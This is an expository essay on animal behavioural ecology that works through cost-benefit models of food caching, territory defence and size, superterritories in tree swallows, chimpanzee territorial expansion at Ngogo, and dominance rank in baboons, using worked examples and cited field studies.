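Uncertainty about the winter can justify a large store even if the animal is very good at finding the food it has stored. Suppose a lean season is equally likely to last any number of days from 1 to 100, and the animal must eat one stored item each day. It needs 50.5 items on average, but each item it recovers, up to the hundredth, adds one percentage point to its chance of survival. If thieves always take 30 per cent of the store, the animal must store 143 items to recover 100.

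| Items stored | Items left after theft | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 35% |
| 72 | 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 143 | 100 | 100% |
| 200 | 140 | 100% |

An animal that stored just enough to cover its average need after theft would die in half of all seasons. If thieves take 30% of its store and the longest season requires 100 items, it must store 143 to be safe, or 2.8 times the average need. Storing more would not improve its chances of survival. In a season of average length, thieves would take 43 items, the animal would eat about 50, and another 50 would be left over. Someone who dug up the leftovers might wrongly conclude that the animal had stored without regard to need.

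Each stored item adds 0.7 percentage points to the animal's chance of survival, so storing it is worthwhile only if the effort and the exposure to predators reduce that chance by less. If the reduction is the same for every item, the animal should store either 143 items or none. If the reduction grows as nearby food runs out, the animal should stop when storing the next item would reduce its chance of survival by 0.7 points.

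Unpredictable theft justifies a still larger store. If thieves are equally likely to take 10 or 50 per cent, the average loss is still 30 per cent, but the animal now needs 200 items to be safe in the worse case, almost four times the average need. Items beyond the first 111 help only when theft is heavy, and each adds 0.25 points, so they are worth storing only if doing so takes little effort.

Brodin and colleagues put the limit elsewhere. In their model survival keeps rising with every extra item recovered, and only the cost of storing makes the bird stop. Storing *h* items multiplies survival by *e*^(−*kh*), where *k* measures the cost, and the best store for a subordinate bird is

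*h* = 1/*k* − *h*₀

where *h*₀ is the food it could find in winter without storing any. If 1/*k* is 40,000 and *h*₀ is 10,000, the bird should store 30,000 items. If storing becomes twice as costly, it should store only 10,000.

If owners have no recovery advantage, theft does not change this result. The thief takes the same share of the subordinate's food however much is stored, so theft lowers the subordinate's survival without changing the best amount to store. In the lean-season example, by contrast, theft raises the best amount from 100 items to 143 because the animal needs a fixed number to last the longest season. Insurance against theft therefore explains a large surplus well only where falling short of some threshold is especially harmful. Nutcrackers may face such a threshold. According to the Fire Effects Information System, a US Forest Service database, they probably survive the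 winter and breed successfully only in years when both parents have stored enough seed.

### Stores that pass to others

Robin and Jacobs report that red squirrel mothers sometimes abandon an established territory and leave it to a daughter, along with the midden where they store cones. This helps the daughter because a young squirrel has to acquire a territory and fill a larder to survive its first winter. Cones that the mother will never eat may therefore still serve the evolved function of storing, because they help her offspring survive. This doesn't show that she gathered them with a daughter in mind.

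Unrelated squirrels can also benefit from a store. Older males have larger middens, and a squirrel that takes over a midden after such a male dies breeds earlier and has greater reproductive success. The dead male's genes gain nothing from this unless the new owner is a relative. We therefore can't infer whom a squirrel was storing for from the amount it leaves behind. Nor does a large midden prove that its owner stored too much, since much of it is discarded cone scales.

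### How general a resource is stored food?

Strauss and Shizuka count food caches as material wealth, along with territories and shelters. Unlike money, though, stored food is useful mainly for feeding the storer and its young. A nutcracker with twice the seeds it needs cannot trade the extra seeds for another bird's help in watching for hawks.

Storing food can even make an animal less safe. Robin and Jacobs describe eastern grey squirrels that bury their preferred nuts in the open, where there are fewer thieves but a greater risk from predators. The squirrels cannot later exchange this more secure food supply for safety. Stored food has few uses, though a red squirrel's midden is a partial exception because it comes with the territory around it.

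## Territory: when defending space pays and how large it grows

A red squirrel eats the cones in its midden, but the ground it defends around the midden may contain a nest site and cover from predators as well as more food. In many species, the owner of a territory can also attract a mate there. Space is therefore a better candidate than stored seeds for a general-purpose resource.

An animal's home range is the area it regularly visits. Its territory is the area from which it keeps others out by chasing, fighting, singing or leaving scent. An animal may defend all, part or none of its home range, and most species defend no territory. The ornithology lecture notes *Territoriality & Coloniality* count most birds as territorial, but under a broad definition that includes defending an area for only part of the year, "even if just a nest site". Nearly every animal needs space, so the need for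 space cannot by itself explain which animals fight for it.

### When defence pays

Brown (1964), in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems*, explains differences in territorial behaviour between species by competition and economic defendability. Animals compete for something, in his sense, when there is less of it than would be best for all the animals that use it. It is economically defendable when the benefits of defending it outweigh drawbacks such as lost time and energy, missed opportunities and risk of injury. Brown expects territorial behaviour to evolve where something an animal needs meets both conditions.

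Brandt's cormorants nest on islands and cliffs along the Pacific coast of North America. The male defends his nest and a few feet of bare ground around it, but he gets all his food from the sea. He could not keep other birds away from the fish there, so no amount of competition for them would produce a feeding territory. A male sage grouse might be able to keep rivals away from a patch of food, but Brown cites a field study by Patterson that found no sign of competition for food in the breeding season. Guarding food would waste the male's energy, and defending the area around a nest could attract predators to it. He fights over a small display site among other males, where the dominant birds obtained 74 per cent of 174 observed matings.

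The cormorant defends space only for nesting and the grouse only for display, and both leave their feeding grounds open to others. A calculating agent might do the same, since it would gain nothing by guarding what is plentiful or what it cannot hold. But a grouse with an inherited drive to display and fight in spring would also do this without calculating anything.

Brown explains the evolved function of territory by its advantages to the individual. The zoologist Wynne-Edwards had proposed that territorial behaviour evolved to keep populations from growing too large. Brown objects that if every member of a population benefited equally, territorial birds would leave no more offspring than the rest, and the genes behind their behaviour would not become more common.

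### The sunbird's energy budget

A risk of injury is hard to weigh against a meal. Frank Gill and Larry Wolf reduced this problem by studying the golden-winged sunbird of Kenya, which lives close to its energy limits. It weighs about 15 grams, feeds on nectar and can starve if it goes a day without food. Gill recalled in an interview (Sridhar 2020, *Revisiting Gill and Wolf 1975*) that they had planned to measure costs and benefits in animal behaviour generally, and he called Brown's papers "seminal". Gill and Wolf's study of sunbird territories became a textbook example.

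College of the Holy Cross' *Modeling Resource Competition* reproduces the estimates from the 1975 paper. Sitting costs a sunbird 0.4 kilocalories an hour, foraging about 1.0 and chasing intruders 3.0. The bird sleeps for about 14 hours and uses roughly 13 kilocalories over the whole day. A microlitre of nectar contains about 0.7 calories, and each flower takes the bird 1.5 seconds. If flowers hold an average of *V* microlitres, the hours of foraging it needs each day are

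*T* = 7.74/*V*

The bird must forage for 3.87 hours at 2 microlitres per flower, and for 2.58 hours at 3 microlitres. If defending the flowers raises the average from 2 to 3, the bird saves about 1.3 hours of foraging. Sitting uses 0.6 kilocalories an hour less than foraging, so spending that time sitting saves 0.78 kilocalories. On 19 and 20 April the birds used 0.84 kilocalories a day on chases, or 0.28 hours of chasing at 3.0 kilocalories an hour. Chasing uses 2.6 kilocalories an hour more than sitting, so defence used an extra 0.728 kilocalories a day.

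Textbooks commonly give these two figures, and they do follow from the paper's estimates. But the gain is only 52 calories, or 0.4 per cent of the daily energy budget, and it depends on which days are used. On 14 and 15 April the birds spent more time chasing, and by the same calculation defence used 793 calories, slightly more than it saved. In late March it used about 598. Gill and Wolf also had to estimate the sunbird's energy use, taking its resting rate from a closely related species and the energy used in flight from a general equation. Errors in either could easily exceed 52 calories.

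Extra nectar saves less time when flowers are already full, and this is the more reliable part of the argument. The table assumes that defence always adds 1 microlitre per flower and always uses 728 calories.

| Nectar per flower, without and with defence | Foraging time saved | Energy saved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 microlitres | 3.87 hours | 2,322 calories | 1,594 calories |
| 2 and 3 microlitres | 1.29 hours | 774 calories | 46 calories |
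| 3 and 4 microlitres | 0.65 hours | 387 calories | −341 calories |
| 4 and 5 microlitres | 0.39 hours | 232 calories | −496 calories |

Defence is worthwhile only in the first two rows. This agrees with the paper's conclusion, as Sridhar summarises it, that territories were worth keeping when nectar was low but not when it was high. There is also a lower limit, because a sunbird could not collect enough energy in a ten-hour day if even defended flowers held less than about 0.77 microlitres.

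In this calculation, a sunbird with a territory meets the same energy need as one without, but it does so sooner and then sits instead of feeding more. This is not evidence that its appetite for nectar is bounded, because a fixed need is one of the calculation's assumptions.

The calculation also assumes that defended flowers are fuller because of the defence, and not because territorial birds choose better flowers. Gill and Wolf (1979), in *Nectar Loss by Golden-Winged Sunbirds to Competitors*, provide some evidence for this. They marked flowers and recorded every visitor for four hours each morning. Without rivals, territorial males would have found an average of 3.9 microlitres per flower and non-territorial males 4.4, so the territorial males had not chosen richer flowers. But territorial males lost only 8 per cent of this nectar to other birds, while non-territorial males lost between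 36 and 46 per cent.

Combining the two studies gives an estimate of what a territorial male would lose by giving up his territory. If rivals then took 36 to 46 per cent of his nectar, he would have to forage for another 0.9 to 1.5 hours a day, using about 550 to 900 calories. He would save 728 calories by not defending, so he could end up with either a net gain or a net loss. The real loss might well have been higher. Most of the data on territorial males came from the dry summer of 1973, when sunbirds crowded around a few flowering plants, and most of the data on the others came from 1975, when flowers were more plentiful and birds generally did not defend them. A male who stopped defending his flowers in 1973 would probably have faced more thieves. The difference between the years fits Brown's theory, although the two years could have differed in other ways.

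### How large a territory should be

A territory can be worth defending and still be too large. For example, an animal might choose among five plots of equal size. The first would bring it 10 units of benefit and the others 7, 5, 3 and 1, because an animal with plenty of food has less use for more. Defending the first plot would use up 1 unit and defending the others 2, 4, 6 and 9, because a longer boundary lets in more rivals. The animal does best with three plots, which leave it 15 units ahead, because defending a fourth would use up 6 units and bring in only 3.

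If the animal could add land in small pieces, it would stop when the next piece would take as much to defend as it yielded. This point can come well before defence becomes a loss overall. All five plots together would return 26 units and take 22 to defend, so the animal could hold nearly twice the best amount of land and still gain 4 units. Zammarelli, Ayres and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *Territory Sizes and Patterns of Habitat Use by Forest Birds Over Five Decades* that theory does not generally favour the largest territory an animal could hold.

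An animal may need less land when each hectare has more food, depending on what it gains from the extra food. College of the Holy Cross presents two models by the ecologist Tom Schoener that differ in how benefits grow with territory size. The models lead to very different conclusions about whether territories should be larger in rich or poor habitats.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let a territory of *A* hectares yield *fA* units of food a day and cost *A*² units to defend. An animal that needs a fixed 16 units after paying for defence will take the smallest territory that satisfies

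*fA* − *A*² = 16

An animal that gains from every extra unit will instead take *f*/2 hectares, the area that maximizes *fA* − *A*². The table shows what happens when the food on each hectare doubles from 10 units to 20, and adds two complications.

| Animal | Area at 10 units per hectare | Area at 20 units per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a fixed 16 units after defence | 2 hectares | 0.8 hectares |
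| Gains from every extra unit | 5 hectares | 10 hectares |
| Gains from every extra unit, but can eat only 30 a day | 3 hectares | 1.5 hectares |
| Gains from every extra unit, but rivals triple the cost of defence on richer land | 5 hectares | 3.3 hectares |

A territory that shrinks when food is added is weak evidence that the owner has a bounded motive. The animal with a fixed need gives up land when food becomes more plentiful, and the animal that always gains takes more. But the animal in the third row has an unlimited use for food and still shrinks its territory, because its stomach is small. In the fourth row, the extra food attracts rivals, and the owner cannot hold as much land.

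The shape of the cost curve also matters. Johnstone (1994), in *Space use by passerine birds*, points out that the costs in such models come from time budgets and laboratory estimates, and that they may rise at a constant, increasing or decreasing rate, depending on the assumptions. If each extra hectare cost less to defend than the one before, the animals in the example could have reason to keep expanding.

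### When flowers or neighbours disappear

Rufous hummingbirds set up feeding territories at stops on their 2,000-mile migration from the Pacific Northwest to southern Mexico. Stanford University's *Optimally Foraging Hummers*, which introduces research by Carpenter, Paton and Hixon, describes them driving off other hummingbirds, moths, butterflies and bees. The hummingbirds also drain the flowers at the edge of the territory as early in the day as they can, which leaves less for intruders. In eastern Arizona, Kodric-Brown and Brown found that territories varied 100-fold in area but only fivefold in the number of flowers (*Influence of Economics, Interspecific Competition, and Sexual Dimorphism on Territoriality of Migrant Rufous Hummingbirds*, 1978). The birds seem to have defended a supply of flowers and taken as much land as that required.

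An experiment by Hixon and colleagues in 1983 supports this reading. Eberhard and Ewald (1994) report that rufous hummingbirds expanded their territories when there were fewer flowers in them. Under the simplest version of the model, the birds should have given up land instead if they gained from every extra unit of nectar, as birds fattening up for a long flight might seem to. They may have needed a fixed amount each day, or they may have wanted as much as possible but been unable to digest more. Intruders could also have affected territory size. Eberhard and Ewald note that the experiment did not measure intruders, although the time the birds spent on defence did not change.

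Food does not explain every hummingbird territory. Armstrong, in *Economics of Breeding Territoriality in Male Calliope Hummingbirds*, concluded that breeding males were not defending energy supplies, directly or indirectly, and suggested that the territories may matter for courtship. A biologist who saw such a male guarding a patch with more nectar than the bird could drink might wrongly conclude that it was defending the patch to secure surplus food.

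In other animals, rivals seem to affect territory size more than food does. Eberhard and Ewald cite experiments on two species of reef fish whose territories shrank when researchers added competitors but did not respond to changes in food. Zammarelli and colleagues studied seven songbird species and found that each had smaller territories when it was more numerous. They used maps that Richard Holmes and his co-workers had drawn in a New Hampshire forest since 1969, mainly by noting where neighbouring males sang against each other. Over the years, the number of birds on the 10-hectare plot varied between twofold and 22-fold, depending on the species.

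This is partly arithmetic, because if birds fill a plot and their territories do not overlap, twice as many birds must have half as much land each. The result is still informative, because the established birds could have kept their territories at full size and forced newcomers onto poorer ground. Zammarelli and colleagues tested for this and found that territories shrank as numbers rose in both preferred and less preferred habitat.

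They also cite experiments in which researchers removed some great tits and black-throated blue warblers. The remaining birds took larger territories and raised more young. Evidently they could have used more land before, but their neighbours had kept them from expanding, so the old boundary reflected a limit on their capability. The experiments do not show how far the birds would have expanded with no neighbours at all.

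*The Effect of Intruder Density on Territoriality and Dominance in Male Swimming Crab* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) suggests a different interpretation of shrinking territories, in which the crab may have voluntarily given up some space because a large area was no longer worth holding. Zhu and colleagues gave a male crab a day alone in a tank with food and a shelter, then added one, three or seven intruders. With seven intruders, the first crab occupied a smaller area and spent more time on defence than with one. However, they measured the area the crab moved over in one hour, in a tank 120 centimetres across, and a crab surrounded by seven others may simply have had less room to move.

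### Adding food

Researchers can test the expected effect of food on a larger scale by feeding wild animals and tracking where they go. An animal that finds enough food nearby should have less reason to travel. In *No evidence for the consistent effect of supplementary feeding on home range*, Olejarz and Podgórski (2024) list Boutin's 1990 review of feeding experiments among the works that reported smaller ranges. They note that earlier reviews described the effects of feeding but did not statistically analyse how it influenced animals' use of space.

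Olejarz and Podgórski combined 28 studies of 23 species of land mammal, which gave them 64 comparisons between animals with and without extra food. They expressed each difference in home range size in standard deviations, with negative values meaning that fed animals had smaller ranges. The average was −0.30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.71 to 0.11, which is compatible with a fairly large reduction, no effect, or a small increase. This suggests that biologists cannot count on extra food to shrink a mammal's range, but it does not overturn Boutin's review, which covered land vertebrates in general.

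Some of the variation makes sense given the animals' other needs. Females tended to use less space when fed (−0.55), while males changed little (0.13), perhaps because they were also travelling to find mates. Animals with unlimited food tended to have smaller ranges (−0.48), while those with limited food tended to have larger ones (0.79). The largest reduction (−1.1) came from rubbish tips and other food that people had left out unintentionally. Spotted hyenas, for example, expanded their ranges after the waste pits where they had been feeding were closed. But the confidence intervals for all of these estimates include zero, and with so many groups to compare, some differences will arise by chance.

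Where researchers put the food also affects range size. Deer sometimes extended their ranges to reach feeding stations at the edge of the area they normally used, which may be why home ranges grew in five of the nine studies of hoofed mammals. Extending a range to reach food doesn't suggest a stronger desire for space.

In *A mast‐seeding desert shrub regulates population dynamics and behavior of its heteromyid dispersers*, Auger, Meyer and Jenkins (2016) studied a natural change in food supply. They radio-collared kangaroo rats in Utah in 1997, when a common desert shrub produced a heavy seed crop, and again in 1998, when it produced none. In the good year, home range size was unrelated to the density of seeds in the range. In the lean year, animals on poorer ground had larger ranges. Food may therefore affect the use of space mainly when it is scarce, and an experiment that feeds animals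 in a good season could easily find no effect. The study was small, with 14 collared animals in the first year and 11 in the second.

Even a clear change in home range would be an imperfect test of what drives an animal to defend territory. A well-fed animal might make shorter trips but still chase every rival away from the old boundary, so its home range would shrink while its territory stayed the same size. A male looking for mates might roam widely without defending any of the ground he crossed. Some researchers also measure home range by drawing a polygon around all the places where they located an animal, so a single long trip can greatly enlarge the measured range.

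Many of the mammals in these studies may not have been defending space. Where they were, neighbours could have kept the boundaries from moving. Olejarz and Podgórski suggest that many carnivores adjust their ranges to population density, in which case food would have little effect. A better test would be to add food inside a territory, count the intruders, and record where the owner still attacks them.

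## Territories larger than needed and expansion by force

The great tits that took over their missing neighbours' land raised more young there, so they evidently had a use for it. In 1977 the ornithologist Jared Verner suggested that selection could also favour holding land the owner cannot use, because rivals who find no room to settle do not breed, and the owner's young then make up a larger share of the next generation. In Verner's hypothesis, as Harris (1985) summarises it in *Territoriality in Tree Swallows*, territorial behaviour first evolved because it secured food, nest sites or cover, and only later became a way of keeping others from breeding.

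If Verner was right, selection could favour holding more land than the owner needs. In cost-benefit models, extra land is worth little to an animal that already has enough food, but on his hypothesis, land the owner never uses still has value if it would have allowed a rival to breed. Biologists call such a holding a superterritory, and it would be a clear case of surplus acquisition.

### Who gains when a rival cannot breed

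Critics including Getty, Rothstein, and Parker and Knowlton soon objected that the owner of a superterritory bears the whole burden of defending it, while every other breeder also benefits from having one fewer competitor.

Suppose a population has room for *N* breeding pairs. Each pair raises ten young and dies, and the young then compete on equal terms for the *N* places, so each pair fills one place on average. One pair, the excluder, keeps another from breeding, but the fighting takes time, so the excluder raises only nine young.

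| Pairs in the population | Places the excluder's young fill | Places filled by the young of each other breeding pair | Cost at which excluding stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 25% of the brood |
| 11 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 10% |
| 101 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1% |
| 1,001 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.1% |

The pairs that did nothing always do better than the excluder. Among five pairs, the excluder still ends up ahead of the one place it would otherwise have filled, because its young face much less competition. Among 101 pairs, the loss of one rival makes almost no difference, and the excluder has given up a tenth of its brood for it. In general, if excluding takes a fraction *c* of the brood, it pays only when

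*c* < 1/(*N* − 1)

So the behaviour can spread if the population is tiny or if excluding a rival is nearly free.

Excluding other pairs would be easier to sustain once it was common. Suppose a fraction *p* of pairs are excluders, each shuts out one ordinary pair, and they never shut out one another. Selection then favors excluding as long as *c*, the fraction of their broods that excluders lose, is below *p*/(1 − *p*). If a fifth of all pairs are excluders, that limit is a quarter. It is hard for the trait to become that common, which is why Rothstein added a third condition, that few birds move between populations. Newcomers without the trait would keep it rare, and while it is rare it gives excluders little advantage.

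### Spare nest boxes

Harris thought tree swallows met the conditions. These small North American birds nest in holes and readily use nest boxes. In 1979 he reported that some pairs defended a second box they did not need, and that this kept other swallows from breeding. The local populations were small, and he saw no sign that defending the second box harmed the owners.

Robertson and Gibbs proposed a simpler explanation in *Superterritoriality in Tree Swallows* (1982). A swallow might defend a fixed space around its own nest, so if researchers set nest boxes close together, some spare boxes would fall inside that space. They tested this in two Ontario hayfields in the weeks before egg-laying. Six pairs had an empty box within 3.5 metres of their own, and seven had none within 14 metres. The researchers put a stuffed male swallow on a pole 6, 8 or 10 metres from each occupied box and counted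 how often the owners dived at it in three minutes.

At 6 metres, five of the six pairs with spare boxes responded, and so did six of the seven without. At 8 metres, only two pairs with spare boxes and one without responded. The number of dives did not differ significantly between the groups at any distance. The swallows with spare boxes also did not dive significantly more when the model stood on the side with the empty boxes than on the other sides. On that side, it was about 2 metres from an empty box on average. Robertson and Gibbs concluded that the birds were defending a circle around the nest. They accepted that some swallows hold more than one box, but denied that territorial behaviour had evolved to stop others from breeding.

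Harris replied that 13 pairs were too few for a negative result to mean much, which is a fair criticism. Comparing each of the six pairs with each of the seven gives 42 comparisons, and one group would have had to dive more in about 36 of them for a conventionally significant result. The test would therefore probably have missed a moderate difference. However, the results were close to an even split, with the less aggressive group ahead in 17 to 19.5 comparisons, counting ties as half. These data don't suggest a strong effect that a larger sample would have confirmed.

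The two sides also disagreed about movement between populations. Robertson and Gibbs cited a 14-year study in which, on average, 56 per cent of the swallows in a colony had no band from an earlier year, which suggests a steady flow of newcomers. Harris answered that this need not matter if excluding others does not reduce the excluder's own fitness. He used a standard rule from population genetics, that selection outweighs chance when 4*Ns* is greater than 1, where *N* is the population size and *s* is the advantage a trait gives. A single excluder's advantage is about 1/*N*, so 4*Ns* is about 4 in a population of any size. The example above gives the same advantage when *c* is zero. But in a population of about a hundred pairs, a 1 per cent loss of fitness would cancel that advantage, and field observers could easily overlook a loss that small.

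Harris's condition is easiest to meet if Robertson and Gibbs are right about the circle a swallow defends around its nest. A swallow that already attacks every intruder within 6 metres of its nest can defend a box 2 metres away with almost no extra effort. This may reduce its rivals' breeding, as Verner supposed, but the swallow need not have evolved a desire for more space than it needs to protect one nest. Neither side has evidence that a swallow cares whether other swallows breed.

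### Groups that hold the minimum and groups that expand

When animals defend land as a group, it is harder to say how much they need. In 1985 the zoologists Hans Kruuk and David Macdonald distinguished two strategies among carnivores. Contractors hold the smallest area that will support a breeding pair or other basic unit, while expansionists hold more and can therefore live in larger groups.

A contractor's territory may still contain a surplus. Suppose a pair of badgers needs one good feeding patch each night, and each patch is good on half of all nights, independently of the others. The pair will eat on 94 per cent of nights with four patches and 97 per cent with five. If it needs to eat on at least 95 per cent of nights, it must hold five patches, although on an average night it will use one good patch and leave one or two others untouched. A second pair that always fed after the first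 would still find a good patch on 81 per cent of nights.

When a group of contractors gains members, its territory should stay the same size, because the newcomers live on food in the area the original pair already needed. Territory size should depend on how far apart the food patches are, and group size should depend on how rich the patches are. Among expansionists, larger groups should hold larger territories. Biologists have described Ethiopian wolves, which hunt the abundant rodents of the Ethiopian highlands, as expansionists.

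A correlation between group size and territory size does not show why a group expanded, though. A larger group needs more food and can also defeat more neighbours. Its members might want land for its own sake, or they might expand only until each has as much land as before the group grew.

### Killing and expansion at Ngogo

The best-documented case of expansion by force comes from chimpanzees at Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park. Male chimpanzees stay in the community where they were born and defend its territory together. Watts and Mitani report in *Boundary Patrols and Intergroup Encounters in Wild Chimpanzees* that most attacks on neighbours occur when parties made up mainly of adult males patrol the boundary. Patrols take time and energy, and a male who stays at home shares in whatever the others win. This is another form of the excluder's problem. The males tend to attack only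 when they greatly outnumber their target, which reduces the danger. Mitani told Popular Science that 10 to 20 chimpanzees often take part in killing one isolated neighbour (*Chimpanzees' brutal battle for territory leads to a baby boom*).

Between 1998 and 2008, the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, 13 of whom lived to the north-east. In 2009 they began to use that area, which enlarged their territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22 per cent. John Mitani, David Watts and Sylvia Amsler reported this in 2010. Some researchers had suspected that earlier observers at other sites provoked such violence by feeding the chimpanzees, but the Ngogo team did not use food, according to the University of Michigan's *Chimpanzee gangs kill for land, new study shows*.

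*Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compared reproduction in the three years before the expansion with the three years after it. Females had 15 infants before and 37 after. Adjusted for the number and ages of the females, the chance that a female gave birth in a given year was about 2.3 times as high after the expansion (95 per cent credible interval 1.3 to 4.0). An infant's chance of dying before the age of three fell from 41 per cent to 8 per cent. At the later rates, a female who lived to 50 could expect 7.4 of her offspring to reach the age of three, compared with 2.2 at the earlier rates.

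This was one expansion by one community, with no similar community that did not expand for comparison. Wood and colleagues checked whether the forest had become more productive and found that the share of trees in fruit was no higher after the expansion than before. They could not separate the effect of more land from the effect of fewer enemies. Neighbouring chimpanzees often kill infants, so killing those neighbours might have saved some Ngogo infants even if the community had never moved into the new area.

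If the females raised more surviving young because of the added land, that land was not surplus in Verner's sense, and the old boundary had been limiting the community's reproduction. The Ngogo chimpanzees behaved like expansionists in Kruuk and Macdonald's terms, but they had a use for the land they took.

### The community divides

*Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the enlarged community polarised in 2015 and had become two groups by 2018. Over the next seven years, members of one group made 24 attacks on the other and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. In UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026), Sandel nevertheless cautions against calling this a civil war.

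The attackers belonged to the smaller group. In 2018, the Western group had 10 males over the age of 12 and the Central group had 30, according to a blog summary of the study, Sciency Thoughts' *Lethal conflict during the fission of a Chimpanzee group* (2026). The Western chimpanzees still pushed the others out of much of the land they had shared, as Kevin Lee, one of the researchers, explains in Arizona State University's *Rare, violent rift discovered in Ngogo chimpanzee group from 'Chimp Empire'* (2026). He describes the Western group as more cohesive. Having more males overall was therefore not enough to hold territory, although the attackers outnumbered their victims in each attack.

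It is less clear that a shortage of land caused the split. *Chimpanzees in Uganda are in a 'civil war'* (Nicioli, 2026) reports that the forest was rich in food and that researchers had not expected the community to divide. Sandel and colleagues suggest possible causes including the group's large size, competition for food and mates, the deaths of several adults in 2014 and a change of dominant male in 2015. According to Sciency Thoughts, they also suggest that the 2009 expansion may have contributed by reducing the outside threat that had helped hold the community together.

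### Did the chimpanzees want land?

Kevin Langergraber, a co-author of the 2025 study, takes the gains in reproduction as a sign that killing neighbours is an evolved, adaptive behaviour (quoted in Arizona State University's *Lethal aggression, territorial expansion in wild chimpanzees lead to more births* (2025)). This is plausible, though a benefit measured today is only indirect evidence of what selection favoured in the past. The claim is about why the behaviour evolved, and it doesn't establish what motivates the chimpanzees to kill.

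A male on patrol might want the fig trees across the border. He might instead want the strangers gone because their calls frighten him, or be drawn to attack any lone outsider when he has enough allies with him. Either of the last two motives could lead to expansion without any desire for land. The males would kill neighbours when the odds were good, and once few were left, the community would begin to feed in places it used to avoid. The decade of killing before the expansion fits this account, but it fits a desire for land equally well, since males who wanted the area might have waited until it was safe.

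The extra births are unlikely to have been the males' goal. They became apparent only over several years, and a male could have noticed them only by comparing the community's birth rate before and after the expansion. He could hardly have learned from such a delayed reward, and few males would have lived through an earlier expansion. He might have learned from a quicker reward, such as a good meal in a part of the forest where he no longer met strangers.

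The attacks after the split are also hard to explain by a desire for land alone. An infant holds no territory, so killing one would bring land only if it drove the mother away or if the attackers were planning years ahead. Some of the adult victims were former companions, so a simple fear of unfamiliar males cannot explain the attacks either. Hostility towards anyone now outside the group would explain the killing of both infants and adults. The Western group also gained land.

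The males' later behaviour doesn't show whether they would become less aggressive once they had enough land, because the community also grew. It had 154 members in early 2010. If we use that number for both dates, the expansion raised its land from about 0.19 to 0.23 square kilometres per head. By about 2015 the community had grown to roughly 200, according to Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*. If the boundary had not moved again, each chimpanzee then had about 0.18 square kilometres, slightly less than before the conquest. The males who began patrolling against their former companions in 2016 may have wanted land without limit, wanted a limited amount that they did not yet have, or not wanted land as such.

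## Dominance rank: what it buys and whether animals want it

Rank, unlike land, depends on other animals giving way, so biologists measure it by watching what happens when two animals meet. If one baboon walks up and the other moves off, the first has won. Sapolsky and Share (2004), in *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons*, used such meetings to rank males, excluding any that involved aggression, so a male could rank first without being seen to fight. After enough meetings, researchers can often put a whole group in order, with each animal yielding to those above it.

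*A comparison of dominance rank metrics reveals multiple competitive landscapes* distinguishes several ways of measuring rank. Simple ordinal rank is an animal's place in the order, and proportional rank adjusts that place for group size. Cardinal measures also estimate how much more powerful each animal is than the next. The choice of measure matters because rank can bring benefits in different ways. An animal in third place yields to two others in any group, but it outranks half of the others in a group of five and 90 per cent of them in a group of 21. If a fruiting bush has room for three animals, third place is equally good in both groups. If an animal loses its food whenever it happens to meet a superior, third place is much better in the larger group.

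### Rank as a form of wealth

Strauss and Shizuka divide animal wealth into three kinds. Material wealth lies outside the body and includes territories, food stores and the empty snail shells that hermit crabs live in. Embodied wealth consists of an animal's own attributes, such as size, strength, fat reserves and knowledge. Relational wealth consists of social ties, including dominance, grooming and huddling. Smith, Smith and Codding (2023) use the same three kinds in *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality*, but they treat power over others as a consequence of wealth, though they accept that power can also bring more wealth.

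Rank is the best candidate among animals for a general-purpose resource because it can be turned into so many other things. *The centennial of the pecking order*, a review of a century of research, lists first access to food, more chances to reproduce and greater survival among its benefits in many species. High rank can also attract allies and, unlike a nutcracker's surplus seeds, can be traded. In many primates, low-ranking females groom high-ranking ones and get support in conflicts in return.

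Unlike seeds or land, rank has a maximum, so we can't conclude that an animal at the top is satisfied just because it has stopped climbing. Rank is also scarce by definition, since one animal can rise only if another falls. Most members of a group would be subordinate even if all of them wanted to be first.

### What high rank brings

The zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe wrote in 1935 that animals dominating many others "thrive, become stout, look contented". Later researchers have found that high rank usually, but not always, goes with greater reproductive success. The benefit can vary widely even within one population, as it does among the baboons of the Amboseli basin in southern Kenya, which biologists have followed since 1971.

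Alberts, Watts and Altmann (2003), in *Queuing and queue-jumping*, analysed mating over 32 group-years (a group-year is one group observed for one year). Higher-ranking males had more access to fertile females over the whole period, but rank predicted mating well in only some of the six-month blocks within it. In some periods the hierarchy worked as a queue for mating. The queue broke down when a group had many adult males, when their ages differed greatly, and when the top male held his place only briefly.

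*Social influences on survival and reproduction* (Alberts 2018), a review by the project's co-leader, reports that the top male in a group with three adult males can expect up to 85 per cent of mating opportunities, while the top male among ten is likely to get less than 20 per cent. In larger groups, lower-ranking males form coalitions against higher-ranking males and mate more often than their rank would predict.

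These percentages exaggerate what the top male loses by living with more rivals. They are based on the assumption that the ratio of females to males is about the same in both groups, so the group with ten males also has more than three times as many females. If there is one unit of mating opportunity per male, the top male gets up to 2.55 units out of 3 in the small group and somewhat less than 2 out of 10 in the large one. He may therefore lose only a modest part of his own matings, even though he loses most of his control over mating in the group.

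For females, rank mainly affects feeding and reproduction. High-ranking baboons of both sexes are interrupted less often while feeding. A female ten places above another resumes her fertile cycles about 33 days sooner after a birth. In a group of 30 adult females, the top female's daughter is likely to mature about six months before the bottom female's. Maturing earlier probably matters little, because the age at which an Amboseli baboon starts to breed has little effect on how many young it produces in its lifetime, far less than how long it lives.

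Female lifespan is also closely linked to social connectedness, a form of relational wealth distinct from rank and measured by how often a female grooms and is groomed. Alberts reports that females at the 75th percentile for connectedness live at least five years longer on average than females at the 25th. Nobody has yet established that grooming causes the difference, since healthier females might simply be more sociable. If it does, a female might gain more from maintaining these relationships than from outranking her companions.

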